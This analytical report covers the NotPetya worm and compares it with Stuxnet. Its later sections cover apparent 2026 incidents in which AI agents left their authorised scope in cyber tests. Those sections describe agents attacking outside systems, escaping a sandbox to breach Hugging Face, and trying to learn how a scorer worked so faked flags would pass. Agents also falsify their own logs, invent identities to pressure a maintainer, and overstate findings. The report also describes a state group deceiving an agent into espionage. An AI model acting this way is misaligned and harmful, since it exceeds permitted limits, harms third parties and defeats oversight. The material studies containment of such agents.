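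Even so, the two methods together were more dangerous than either alone. Suppose a company has patched 999 of its 1,000 computers, and NotPetya starts on a patched one and finds no useful password there. It can still use EternalBlue to reach the unpatched machine. If an administrator has logged in on that machine, the worm may find a password that opens the other 998.

### From a Ukrainian office to the rest of Maersk

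The case of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, shows how the worm spread beyond Ukraine. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs it from public sources. A server in Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded the backdoored update on 22 June. An administrator logged in to the server on 26 June, and NotPetya stole the administrator's password the next day. The worm spread through Maersk's networks in seven minutes and encrypted the infected systems within about an hour.

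According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), the June update contained only the backdoor, and the attackers sent the destructive file on 27 June. The administrator's password was therefore probably still in the server's memory when NotPetya arrived. Idaho National Laboratory instead describes NotPetya as lying dormant on the server for five days.

How far NotPetya searched also depended on the kind of machine it infected. On an ordinary office computer, it searched only the local segment of the network, which has room for about 250 machines. On a server, especially a domain controller (the machine that manages logins for a whole network), it tried to get a list of all the other segments and search those too. If a company ran its Ukrainian branch and its headquarters as one network, that list could include both.

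NotPetya had a limit on its spread. ESET found that it used EternalBlue only against local addresses, whereas WannaCry also attacked computers across the open internet. But whether an address is local depends on how the network is set up, so a computer with a local address can be on another continent. Many companies connect distant offices with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that lets them work as if they were in one building. ESET found that affected companies abroad had VPN links to branches or business partners in Ukraine. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, also reported that the malware crossed borders inside the networks of global firms with Ukrainian offices.

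NotPetya could infect organisations that had no office in Ukraine. Heritage Valley, which runs two hospitals and dozens of clinics in Pennsylvania, caught it through a connection to another organisation's network. Its first computer became infected at 7:23 a.m. local time, a little over two hours after the attackers began sending the malware. NotPetya then stole Heritage Valley's passwords and used them to reach the rest of its computers.

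The attackers had not built in a geographical limit, but a company could still protect itself by cutting its links to Ukraine in time. Microsoft did so after learning that the worm had infected a supplier's device there. Its security chief, Bret Arsenault, recalled having "seconds to make the decision", according to ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*.

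### The limits in the code

NotPetya's own file was called perfc.dat, and the malware exited if the Windows folder already contained a file called "perfc". Researchers soon found this infection marker, so administrators could protect a computer by creating an empty file with that name.

The file protected only the computer that held it, and only if someone put it there before NotPetya arrived, though news reports sometimes called it a kill switch. WannaCry's kill switch had worked on most of that outbreak at once. A company could have used a script to create the NotPetya file on all its machines, but few had time.

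NotPetya also checked for certain running programs, apparently antivirus products. If it found either of two of these, it did not use the leaked attack tools. If it found a third, it overwrote the first ten sectors of the disk, which include the code that starts the computer. NotPetya only changed its method in response to these programs, whereas Stuxnet had given up on a machine if it could not get past the antivirus software.

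Another possible limit was the restart, which NotPetya scheduled for between 10 and 60 minutes after infection. A computer that restarted into the fake disk check could no longer spread the worm. In a follow-up analysis quoted by Channel Post MEA, a trade publication, Microsoft concluded that the malware's limited reach appeared to be "by design" because it had so little time to spread. The timer probably shortened the outbreak, but it was a poor way to keep the worm in one country, since the shortest delay was ten minutes and NotPetya had crossed Maersk's networks in seven. The developers may instead have included the delay to help the worm spread, because a computer that restarted at once would not have infected any others.

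The attackers also limited how long they sent out the malware. Talos saw new organisations infected only during a period of about three hours and twenty minutes, after which the attackers restored the update server's settings. Restoring the settings ended the direct infection of M.E.Doc users, but there is no sign that the attackers could recall the copies already spreading inside companies.

None of these features depended on who owned the computer. Neither Microsoft's analysis nor ESET's describes a check of country, language or organisation before encryption began. The list of victims fits this, since it includes a hospital in Pennsylvania that a working check would have spared.

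### The attackers could identify the companies

The attackers had information they could have used to choose their victims. Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has a legal identification number, the EDRPOU number. ESET found that the backdoor collected all the EDRPOU numbers it could find in M.E.Doc, including several from one computer if an accountant worked for several firms, and sent them to the update server with its requests for commands. ESET concluded that the attackers could identify exactly which organisation each copy of the backdoor was running in.

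American prosecutors allege that the attackers did this in some cases. A website on the update server showed the name that went with each number, and the attackers allegedly used it to look up organisations that had downloaded the backdoor. They could have sent NotPetya to a list of Ukrainian ministries without sending it to Maersk's local office.

It is unknown whether the attackers withheld NotPetya from anyone, because on the evening of the attack someone wiped the machine in France that controlled what was sent.

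Careful selection at this stage would not have been enough to contain NotPetya. If the attackers had sent it only to one Ukrainian bank, it could still have spread to a foreign partner, because it did not check again on each new machine. Checking for an EDRPOU number on every machine would have confined the damage mostly to computers with M.E.Doc, sparing the rest of a targeted company and much of what the developers wanted to destroy in Ukraine.

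A cruder check could have avoided much of that cost. NotPetya's developers could have reversed Conficker's keyboard rule and encrypted only computers with Ukrainian settings. This would have missed Ukrainian computers set up in Russian or English and hit a few machines abroad, but most foreign victims would have kept their data. The developers could have thought of this. Prosecutors allege that three of the officers looked up computer language sets for the Ukrainian alphabet in April, though they may only have needed these to read data from M.E.Doc.

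### Where the damage figures come from

The figure of 65 countries comes from Microsoft, which saw the first infections in Ukraine and then in 64 other countries, including Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Russia and the United States. It counts countries where Microsoft's monitoring found at least one infection, so it does not measure the damage in each one.

Minárik and Idaho National Laboratory both give the worldwide cost as about $10 billion or more. This figure comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg in 2018. No breakdown is public, so nobody outside government can check which losses it includes.

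The losses of individual companies rest on better evidence:

| Victim | Stated loss | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Maersk | $350 million, including $30 million for recovery | The company's former technology chief, in 2019 |
| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express | About $400 million | US indictment |
| A large American drug maker, evidently Merck | More than $500 million | US indictment, which does not name the company |
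| Heritage Valley | More than $2 million | US indictment |

Together these come to about $1.25 billion, or an eighth of the White House estimate. If 2,500 other victims shared the remaining $8.75 billion, each would have lost $3.5 million on average. That is high for a small Ukrainian firm, but a few more multinationals with losses like Maersk's would make the total plausible. Minárik names the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain as another large victim.

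The figures in the table don't all measure the same thing. Most of Maersk's loss was apparently lost business, while prosecutors describe the FedEx and drug-company figures as money spent on responding and recovering. Maersk's recovery figure of $30 million also looks low. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the company replaced 49,000 computers and 3,500 servers, so $30 million would come to about $571 a machine. Either Maersk wiped and reused much of the hardware or the figure leaves out some of the cost.

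Estimates of Ukraine's share of the infections also vary. Minárik puts it at 80 percent of affected systems, based on an early estimate by ESET. Idaho National Laboratory reports 75 percent, and Microsoft found more than 70 percent. These estimates roughly agree, but each depends on what a particular company could see.

Microsoft's count missed many infected machines. It found fewer than 20,000 worldwide, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*, but Maersk alone replaced 52,500. If all of Maersk's machines were outside Ukraine and were the only foreign losses, Ukraine would have had to lose 210,000 machines to account for 80 percent of the total. That is possible, since Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies, which would then have lost about 105 machines each. But there were hundreds of other foreign victims, so Ukraine's true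 share may well have been lower.

Figures for financial losses also leave out some of the harm. Heritage Valley lost access to systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week, and had to repeat patients' pre-surgery laboratory work. The radiation monitoring system at Ukraine's Chernobyl nuclear plant went offline. Cranes and gates stopped working properly at 17 of Maersk's port terminals, and the company took 13 days to restore its global applications.

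### Accident, indifference or warning

ESET considered the foreign damage accidental. Three days after the attack, it wrote that the attackers had underestimated how well the malware could spread and that the malware had gone "out of control". ESET then gave evidence that the attackers had access to M.E.Doc's server, but this does not show how far they expected the malware to spread.

An earlier attack also supports the accident theory. On 18 May the attackers used the M.E.Doc backdoor to release the XData ransomware, which also moved through company networks with stolen passwords. It infected few machines, mostly in Ukraine. ESET later suggested that this was because M.E.Doc's maker had unexpectedly released a clean update the day before, so most users no longer had the backdoor. If the attackers instead thought that this kind of malware didn't spread far, they would have underestimated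 NotPetya. Nobody knows what they concluded, but ESET raised the possibility that XData was a test.

NotPetya also infected computers in Russia, which Russian military officers are unlikely to have wanted.

But the worm's developers had good reason to expect some damage abroad, though they may not have foreseen that it would reach a hospital in Pennsylvania. Gofman called its methods of spreading "sophisticated and well tested", and the developers had written a routine for finding distant parts of a network. They had also had six weeks to learn from WannaCry, and the company numbers they collected would have included those of foreign firms' Ukrainian branches.

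The American indictment supports the view that the officers were indifferent to harm outside Ukraine. Prosecutors accuse them of acting "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties and critical infrastructure worldwide", and describe NotPetya as designed to spread to connected networks belonging to other victims. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release announcing the charges, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, quotes Assistant Attorney General John Demers accusing Russia of "wantonly causing unprecedented damage". These are prosecutors' descriptions of a state of mind, and the indictment quotes no message in which the officers discussed foreign victims. It alleges that they celebrated the attack on 27 June, but they could have been celebrating the damage in Ukraine.

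The same unit's earlier attacks are stronger evidence. According to the indictment, the unit cut power to customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors in 2015, then attacked a transmission company, the finance ministry and the treasury in 2016. In each case it broke into chosen organisations and did its damage there. It was therefore able to target precisely, but in 2017 it chose a method that gave it little control over how far the damage spread.

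Talos offered a third explanation, that the targets were Ukraine and "those organizations that chose to conduct business with Ukraine". On this view, the attack was meant in part to harm companies like Maersk and show other foreign companies that having an office in Ukraine was risky. The choice of M.E.Doc fits this explanation because firms used it to file Ukrainian taxes. The attack's timing, on the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, also fits.

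Both facts also fit an attack meant only to harm Ukraine. M.E.Doc was the best way to reach a large part of the Ukrainian economy at once, and a national holiday is a natural date to attack a country. A warning also works better if its recipients know who sent it, but the attackers disguised NotPetya as ordinary crime and Russia denied involvement. Talos inferred the warning's audience from who used the software and cited no statement by the attackers.

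The attackers' indifference best explains the damage NotPetya did abroad. They probably expected to harm some foreign companies, did not care enough to prevent it, and underestimated the total. There is little direct evidence that they wanted it.

### Whether the law forbade it

Many people have called NotPetya indiscriminate, but no court is known to have ruled on whether it was an indiscriminate attack under the law of armed conflict. Minárik, writing in a reference work for lawyers, gives no verdict. The entry links the case to legal scenarios about other questions, including the leak of state-developed hacking tools. NotPetya would fail the design review that Kaminska and colleagues propose, but existing law is less clear.

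If the law of armed conflict applied, the first problem would be the victims in Ukraine. The indictment lists banks, newspapers and electricity companies. A military may sometimes lawfully attack a power supply, but banks and newspapers are normally civilian, and the rule of distinction forbids targeting civilian objects, however precise the weapon. Proportionality is hard to apply because nobody has identified a military advantage to weigh against the losses at Maersk or Heritage Valley. The ICRC's warning about self-copying malware that spreads without limit fits NotPetya fairly well, though the ICRC's example assumes that the attacker was aiming at a military objective.

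All of this depends on two disputed points. The first is whether the operation was part of an armed conflict. There was fighting in eastern Ukraine, and the prosecutors alleged that the officers meant to undermine, retaliate against or destabilise the country. But states also try to destabilise their neighbours in peacetime, so that aim alone does not connect the worm to the fighting. If the two were connected, the rules could also cover incidental harm to a Danish company, even though Denmark was at peace.

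NotPetya was clearly an "attack" in the legal sense under the ICRC's reading, but under the narrower reading a lawyer could argue that erasing data from a machine whose hardware still works does not damage an object.

Political statements did not settle either point. In *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*, Meyer (2018) reports that the British Foreign Office spoke of "a new era of warfare" and that the White House promised "international consequences". Two years later, American prosecutors brought charges of conspiracy, damage to computers, wire fraud and identity theft, which they can prove without showing that there was a war or that the worm was indiscriminate.

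### NotPetya and Stuxnet compared

| | Stuxnet | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| First victims | Five organisations with a presence in Iran | Organisations that used M.E.Doc |
| How it travelled further | USB drives, project files and local networks | Internal networks and links between companies |
| Check before doing damage | Controller model, attached equipment and motor speed | No check of country or owner |
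| Limit on duration | Stopped installing after 24 June 2012 | Infected computers restarted within about an hour |
| Known harm outside the target country | About 40,000 infected computers, but no documented physical damage | About $1.25 billion in losses at three companies alone |

The two designs failed to limit spread in much the same way. Both worms stayed largely within private networks, but companies connect those networks to their business partners.

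Stuxnet did far less harm than NotPetya, partly because it checked that the equipment it found matched a description of its target before changing the equipment's speed. Its payload was also written for industrial controllers, and most of the computers it infected had none attached, so the payload would have had nothing to act on there even without the check. NotPetya's payload worked on almost any Windows computer, so it needed a target check far more than Stuxnet did.

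The attackers' aims probably explain much of the difference. Stuxnet's operators needed secrecy, while NotPetya's wanted immediate, visible damage. Talos pointed out that NotPetya's operators gave up their access to most of Ukraine's businesses to cause that damage. It thought the operators were unlikely to have done this unless they had, or could easily get, similar access to the targets they cared about most.

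## Tests and incidents: AI agents that left their authorised scope

The NotPetya worm could not identify its victims, although its operators could. People who run an AI agent can try to avoid this problem by telling it what it may attack, connecting it only to approved machines, or describing the target and letting it look for a match. In tests during 2026, agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models went outside their authorised scope despite limits like these. In several cases, though, the testers had left a limit out or set it up wrongly.

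Nearly all of these agents belonged to laboratories and were being tested on their hacking ability, so someone had already told them to break into something. None was a government's cyber weapon. The best documented case of state use is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which people chose the targets.

### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave it a security test inside a simulated internet. AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 percent of runs, without being asked to. In such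 an attack, the intruder plants code in software that the victims install themselves, as NotPetya's operators did with M.E.Doc. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed an out-of-scope attack of this kind in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, which is direct evidence that an agent can break an explicit written limit. It is hard to say how much the clearer wording helped without a rate for these attacks under the new instructions.

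Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Raymond and colleagues' hybrid controls similarly refer decisions to an operator. This protects bystanders only if a person reads the request and the tool waits for that person's answer.

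According to AISI, the test's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed the simulation and acted differently because of it. A model might attack more freely if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave better if it suspects it is being tested. AISI thinks it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI's launch announcement portrayed Astra as far better behaved than Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. Socket objected that the announcement left out the independent findings, although OpenAI had described them in the longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A model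 that respects its scope in one kind of task may well break it in another.

### What the rates imply over ten runs

Anyone who uses an agent repeatedly needs to know how likely it is that at least one run will go wrong. If each run has the same probability p of a breach and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one breach in ten runs is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. At AISI's rates:

GPT-6 Astra: 1 − 0.708¹⁰ = 0.97, or 97 percent

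GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 − 0.937¹⁰ = 0.48, or 48 percent

So even Sol's rate, which looks low for a single run, would give almost an even chance of a breach in ten.

These figures come from one simulated task with the classifiers off, so they do not predict how often an agent would leave its scope in a real operation. Turning the classifiers off makes the test less representative of the products the public uses, but perhaps not of a state's tools, since a government running its own model would be unlikely to keep a filter that blocked hacking. However, a government might also write tighter instructions and have someone watch the agent.

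The runs may not be independent either. Suppose Astra always attacked in 29.2 percent of scenarios and never in the others. Ten runs of a single scenario would then have a 29.2 percent chance of producing a breach, the same as one run. Agents can also influence one another, so one breach can make the next more likely. AISI had already seen that happen in July.

The rates also count only completed supply-chain attacks. They exclude failed attempts, even though these might have harmed someone on a real network.

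### AISI's 122 runs on the live internet

The July test used seven models and two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents real internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had again switched off the developers' classifiers. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

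| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21 percent |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3 percent |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 percent |

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the number of runs is a better guide than the number of actions. That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

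One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found the accounts and files it had left behind and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs that left the scope were therefore not independent, so 21 percent is an unreliable estimate of how often the model would do so by itself.

The test had few limits that could have failed. AISI had not told the agents to leave the wider internet alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to wrongly believe that the challenge had no solution within its scope. This mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had put a barrier between the agents and its own systems, but no agent tried to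 break through it, so the test provides little evidence of its strength.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the agents' open internet access and the lack of classifiers. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but 112 runs under the same conditions produced no attacks. AISI knew the agents could reach real people but had not expected them to target anyone.

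AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. It ended every run within an hour. By 1 October AISI had reported changes to the security of its test environments, and it ran a harder test, published in December, without internet access.

In that test, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in all 23 completed runs, while Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's admission that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The testers had again misjudged what their agents could reach, but this time a wider barrier separated the agents from everyone else.

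The December result is also relevant to how strong such barriers need to be. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had planted no route into the network and that the agents developed new techniques during the test. But no human defenders were watching, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

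### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped its isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts the disclosure.

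The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On 8 July OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proved it had succeeded. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with one another, but about 1,200 found a way and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

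The 700 agents that attacked an outsider were 58 percent of the 1,200 that had found the others, so that rate can't be applied to agents in general. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in all, to take an illustrative figure, the attackers made up 3.5 percent. Even if the share was that small, Hugging Face still faced hundreds of agents dividing up the work.

Two mistakes about the task also contributed to the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible assignment, because the weakness they were supposed to use did not let anyone break in. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flags anyway, but they believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained a flag and reject it if they had cheated. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check.

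Two network limits failed in this case: the separation between agents and the barrier around the test. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it lay outside their assigned tasks. A reader's comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the discussion site LessWrong quotes a passage saying that at least one agent refused because it judged another agent's actions malicious. This refusal shows that an agent could reach the right conclusion from similar evidence, but it did not stop the others.

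METR also found that agents had researched ways to falsify records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Investigators of a breach may therefore be unable to rely on an agent's log as much as analysts relied on Stuxnet's.

METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis, and their data missed a small part of the activity. Another reader on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same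 day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but METR did not check that report's claims.

### Anthropic's agents and what they took their targets to be

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Among 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth, from January 2026, and reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no other cases as severe.

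All four incidents happened in exercises that the same outside company had built. Each agent had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a flag. Anthropic told the agents that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Nobody told them which systems were in scope, so the only remaining limit was their own judgement of what they had reached.

| Model | What it reached | What it took this to be | What ended the attack |
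|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software registry, 15 outside systems that installed its malicious code, and a security company's database | Part of a simulation | The session ran out of time |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | A real company that was part of the exercise | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
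| An internal research model | Systems near its target that belonged to outsiders | Other competitors' targets in a copy of the internet | It recognised a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A machine belonging to an outsider | Equipment for the exercise | It used up its processing allowance |

Opus 4.7 made the kind of error that target fingerprinting is meant to prevent. It matched the target on one feature, the name, which a real company happened to share. It took being able to reach the company as further evidence, but this was weak evidence because its open connection would have let it reach almost any company. It then downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

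Anthropic replayed key moments of this run and found that the model questioned who owned the system, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5 percent of replays. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it usually said yes. When they asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had. The model could make the check but seldom did so unprompted, whereas a worm's target check runs every time the code reaches it.

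Mythos 5 showed a different weakness, in that it had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet but misread most of it. During the incident, it clearly stated that what it saw was real in only about 1 percent of its actions. When Anthropic later showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, they classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems.

Anthropic replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 was about to settle on its plan and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of replays with or without the added signs. Only a plain statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the malicious code as it had before. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do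 the same thing in 22 percent of replays.

These experiments led Anthropic to correct its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It thought the models had believed they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. It now blames the models' biased reasoning and their readiness to pursue the task even when this could do harm.

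Anthropic had also noted in July that its newest model, which was internal, had stopped once it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The rate was about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released later. These newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems.

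Anthropic studied its own models and used other AI models to classify much of the evidence, so its exact percentages deserve some caution. However, it published the Mythos 5 transcript, and METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

Other cases are less well documented. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 4 August that two outside testing organisations, including AISI, had found more attacks on third parties. Help Net Security reported that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Too little is known about the Medicare case to say which limit failed.

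### How long an instruction held

Anthropic also tested what effect a written limit might have had by replaying the Mythos 5 run from points close to the harmful actions and inserting a reminder that only the systems and accounts named in the task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next action | 90 percent |
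| One turn earlier | 55 percent |
| Two turns earlier | 45 percent |
| Three turns earlier | 40 percent |
| No reminder | 0 percent |

The full run contained nearly 1,900 actions. An instruction that loses half its effect in two or three turns would have to be repeated constantly to last through a run of that length, whereas Stuxnet's date check, though crude, did not weaken with use.

The experiment may understate how well a clear instruction works when it is given at the start. Anthropic inserted its reminder during an attack, and it suspects that the model continued partly because it had already begun. An agent that knew its scope from the start might never have made the plan. Anthropic suggested in July that such an instruction would probably have kept its models off the internet altogether. AISI's September test gives some reason to doubt this, because Astra occasionally attacked outside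 targets even after AISI had spelled out the scope.

Opus 4.7 responded better to a clear refusal of permission. In replays of its run, it interacted with the real company's system 69 percent of the time. Evidence that the company was a long-established business hardly changed this. A notice on the system saying access was not permitted cut the figure to 23 percent, and most of the remaining interactions were harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The notice on the system resembles the special file that Bellovin and colleagues considered for hospitals, and has the same drawback, since a legitimate target could put one up too.

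Two of the incidents also exposed a gap in the limits on duration. The internal model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, but the agent kept running and looked for the target elsewhere. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the stop command didn't work. The model tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into someone else's machine.

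Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a working way to quit and a promise that quitting would carry no penalty. When the replay started at the point where the target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. A simple exit would probably have prevented this attack if it had been available before the agent started looking for other targets.

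Monitoring can also stop an agent that has ignored its instructions, but a monitor can make the same mistake as the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

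### A state's use of an agent

Unlike the people running these tests, those behind the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 wanted to attack outsiders. Anthropic judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

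This arrangement looks more like SUNBURST than Stuxnet. The operators could follow the work remotely and decide how far to go with each victim, so they did not have to rely entirely on limits built into the tool. Anthropic described no attack on an organisation the operators had not chosen. That is limited evidence that the agent stayed within its scope, because the company had detailed knowledge only of what happened on its own service. Outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90 percent estimate without the records behind it.

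The operators had persuaded the model to help by telling it that it worked for a legitimate security company and was carrying out a defensive test. The agent was therefore wrong about its authorisation from the start, as Opus 4.7 would be the following year, but in this case the operators had deliberately misled it. A model's reluctance to act without permission does not restrain a state that deceives it in this way.

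Anthropic also found that the agent overstated its results. It sometimes claimed to have obtained login details, which then did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because the operators had to check the agent's claims.

In a spying operation, a false claim of this kind mostly wastes the operators' time. In sabotage, it could damage the wrong factory if the payload ran because an agent mistakenly reported that it had reached the right one. This is an inference from one kind of error to another, since Anthropic's examples concerned what the agent had found, not which organisation it was in. But an agent can get the organisation wrong too, as Opus 4.7 did when it spent about 1,800 actions failing to find its flag and then accepted a company with a similar name. Stuxnet's check of a controller's model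 number, by contrast, gave the same answer however long the worm had been searching.

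## Which limits would still hold when the tool can change its own methods

Stuxnet's target check protected other factories because the worm had almost no way to reach its sabotage code without passing the check. Its developers had written all of its actions, so they could put the check before the harmful ones. They left a gap, because a controller that had finished its waiting period could trigger others that had not. But a reviewer could have found the gap before release, since it was in the code.

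An AI agent can find methods that nobody programmed, so a limit built into one program may not hold. Suppose its operators give it a program that disables a machine only after confirming the serial number. The agent may instead disable the machine with ordinary administrator commands, which don't check the serial number. It might do this just because the commands are quicker, without trying to evade the check.

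A limit therefore restrains an agent only if it is part of something that the agent needs for every harmful action and cannot alter. The serial-number check fails this test because the agent can act without the program that contains it, as does a time limit stored on a computer that the agent administers, since the agent could change it. Processors and network connections are better places for a limit, as long as someone other than the agent controls them.

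What agents can alter depends on their skill, which keeps improving, so a barrier that contained last year's agents may not contain newer ones. OpenAI had isolated its test environment, but its agents got out through a previously unknown flaw.

### One server, one deadline

Suppose a government authorises an agent to disable a single server before 1 July. The server handles orders at a military depot abroad. Officials know the server's name, network address and serial number, and they have told the agent to leave every other machine undamaged.

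Whether a limit holds depends largely on where the AI model runs. If it runs on the government's own computers, the agent sends its commands to the depot over a network, and the government can cut it off by stopping the model. If the depot has no outside connection, the agent must carry a model with it and run it on a machine inside. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls small models that make decisions on a compromised machine without outside guidance "agentic implants". It adds that Google has already reported early versions of such AI-powered malware in real use.

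An agent that carries its own model needs one small enough to run on whatever computer it finds. That model will probably be less capable than one in a data centre, so an agent that nobody can supervise may also have poorer judgement.

| Limit | Agent using a model on the government's computers | Agent carrying its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Target fingerprint | Binds only the tools that contain it | The same |
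| Keyed payload | Protects that payload, but the agent may not need it | The same |
| Expiry date | Stops the agent, but not programs it has left behind | Relies on a check that the agent may be able to change |
| Copying cap | Limits the number of agents, but not the machines they affect | Relies on a counter, and on how many machines can run the model |
| Recall command | Works as soon as the government stops the model | Has to reach the agent and work against its resistance |
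| Network boundary | Holds as far as the government's own equipment | Only the target's own barriers apply |
| Written instruction | Depends on the agent's judgement | The same, with nobody watching |

The fingerprint still helps the agent identify its target, and a tool that contains the check will not run on the wrong machine. But an agent with full control of a server can usually disable the server without a special tool. The government could withhold a destructive program until the fingerprint matches. This would prevent only the damage that the agent could not do by other means. The government would also have to read the serial number itself, because agents have misreported what they found.

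Environmental keying is harder to get past, because an agent cannot break good encryption by reasoning. On the wrong server the payload would stay unreadable, as Gauss's has. Keying helps less when the agent can easily write a replacement payload. Stuxnet's sabotage code drew on detailed knowledge of one plant's centrifuges, and an agent without that knowledge would struggle to reproduce it. Disabling an ordering system takes much less knowledge, so keying would add little protection at the depot.

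The deadline works well if the government hosts the model, because the agent can't make new decisions after the government stops it on 30 June. But any programs it has left on other machines may keep running. These can have their own expiry dates, but someone has to make sure the agent includes them. The deadline must also apply to the agent, not just to its target. One of Anthropic's models kept running after its target had shut down and looked for the target elsewhere.

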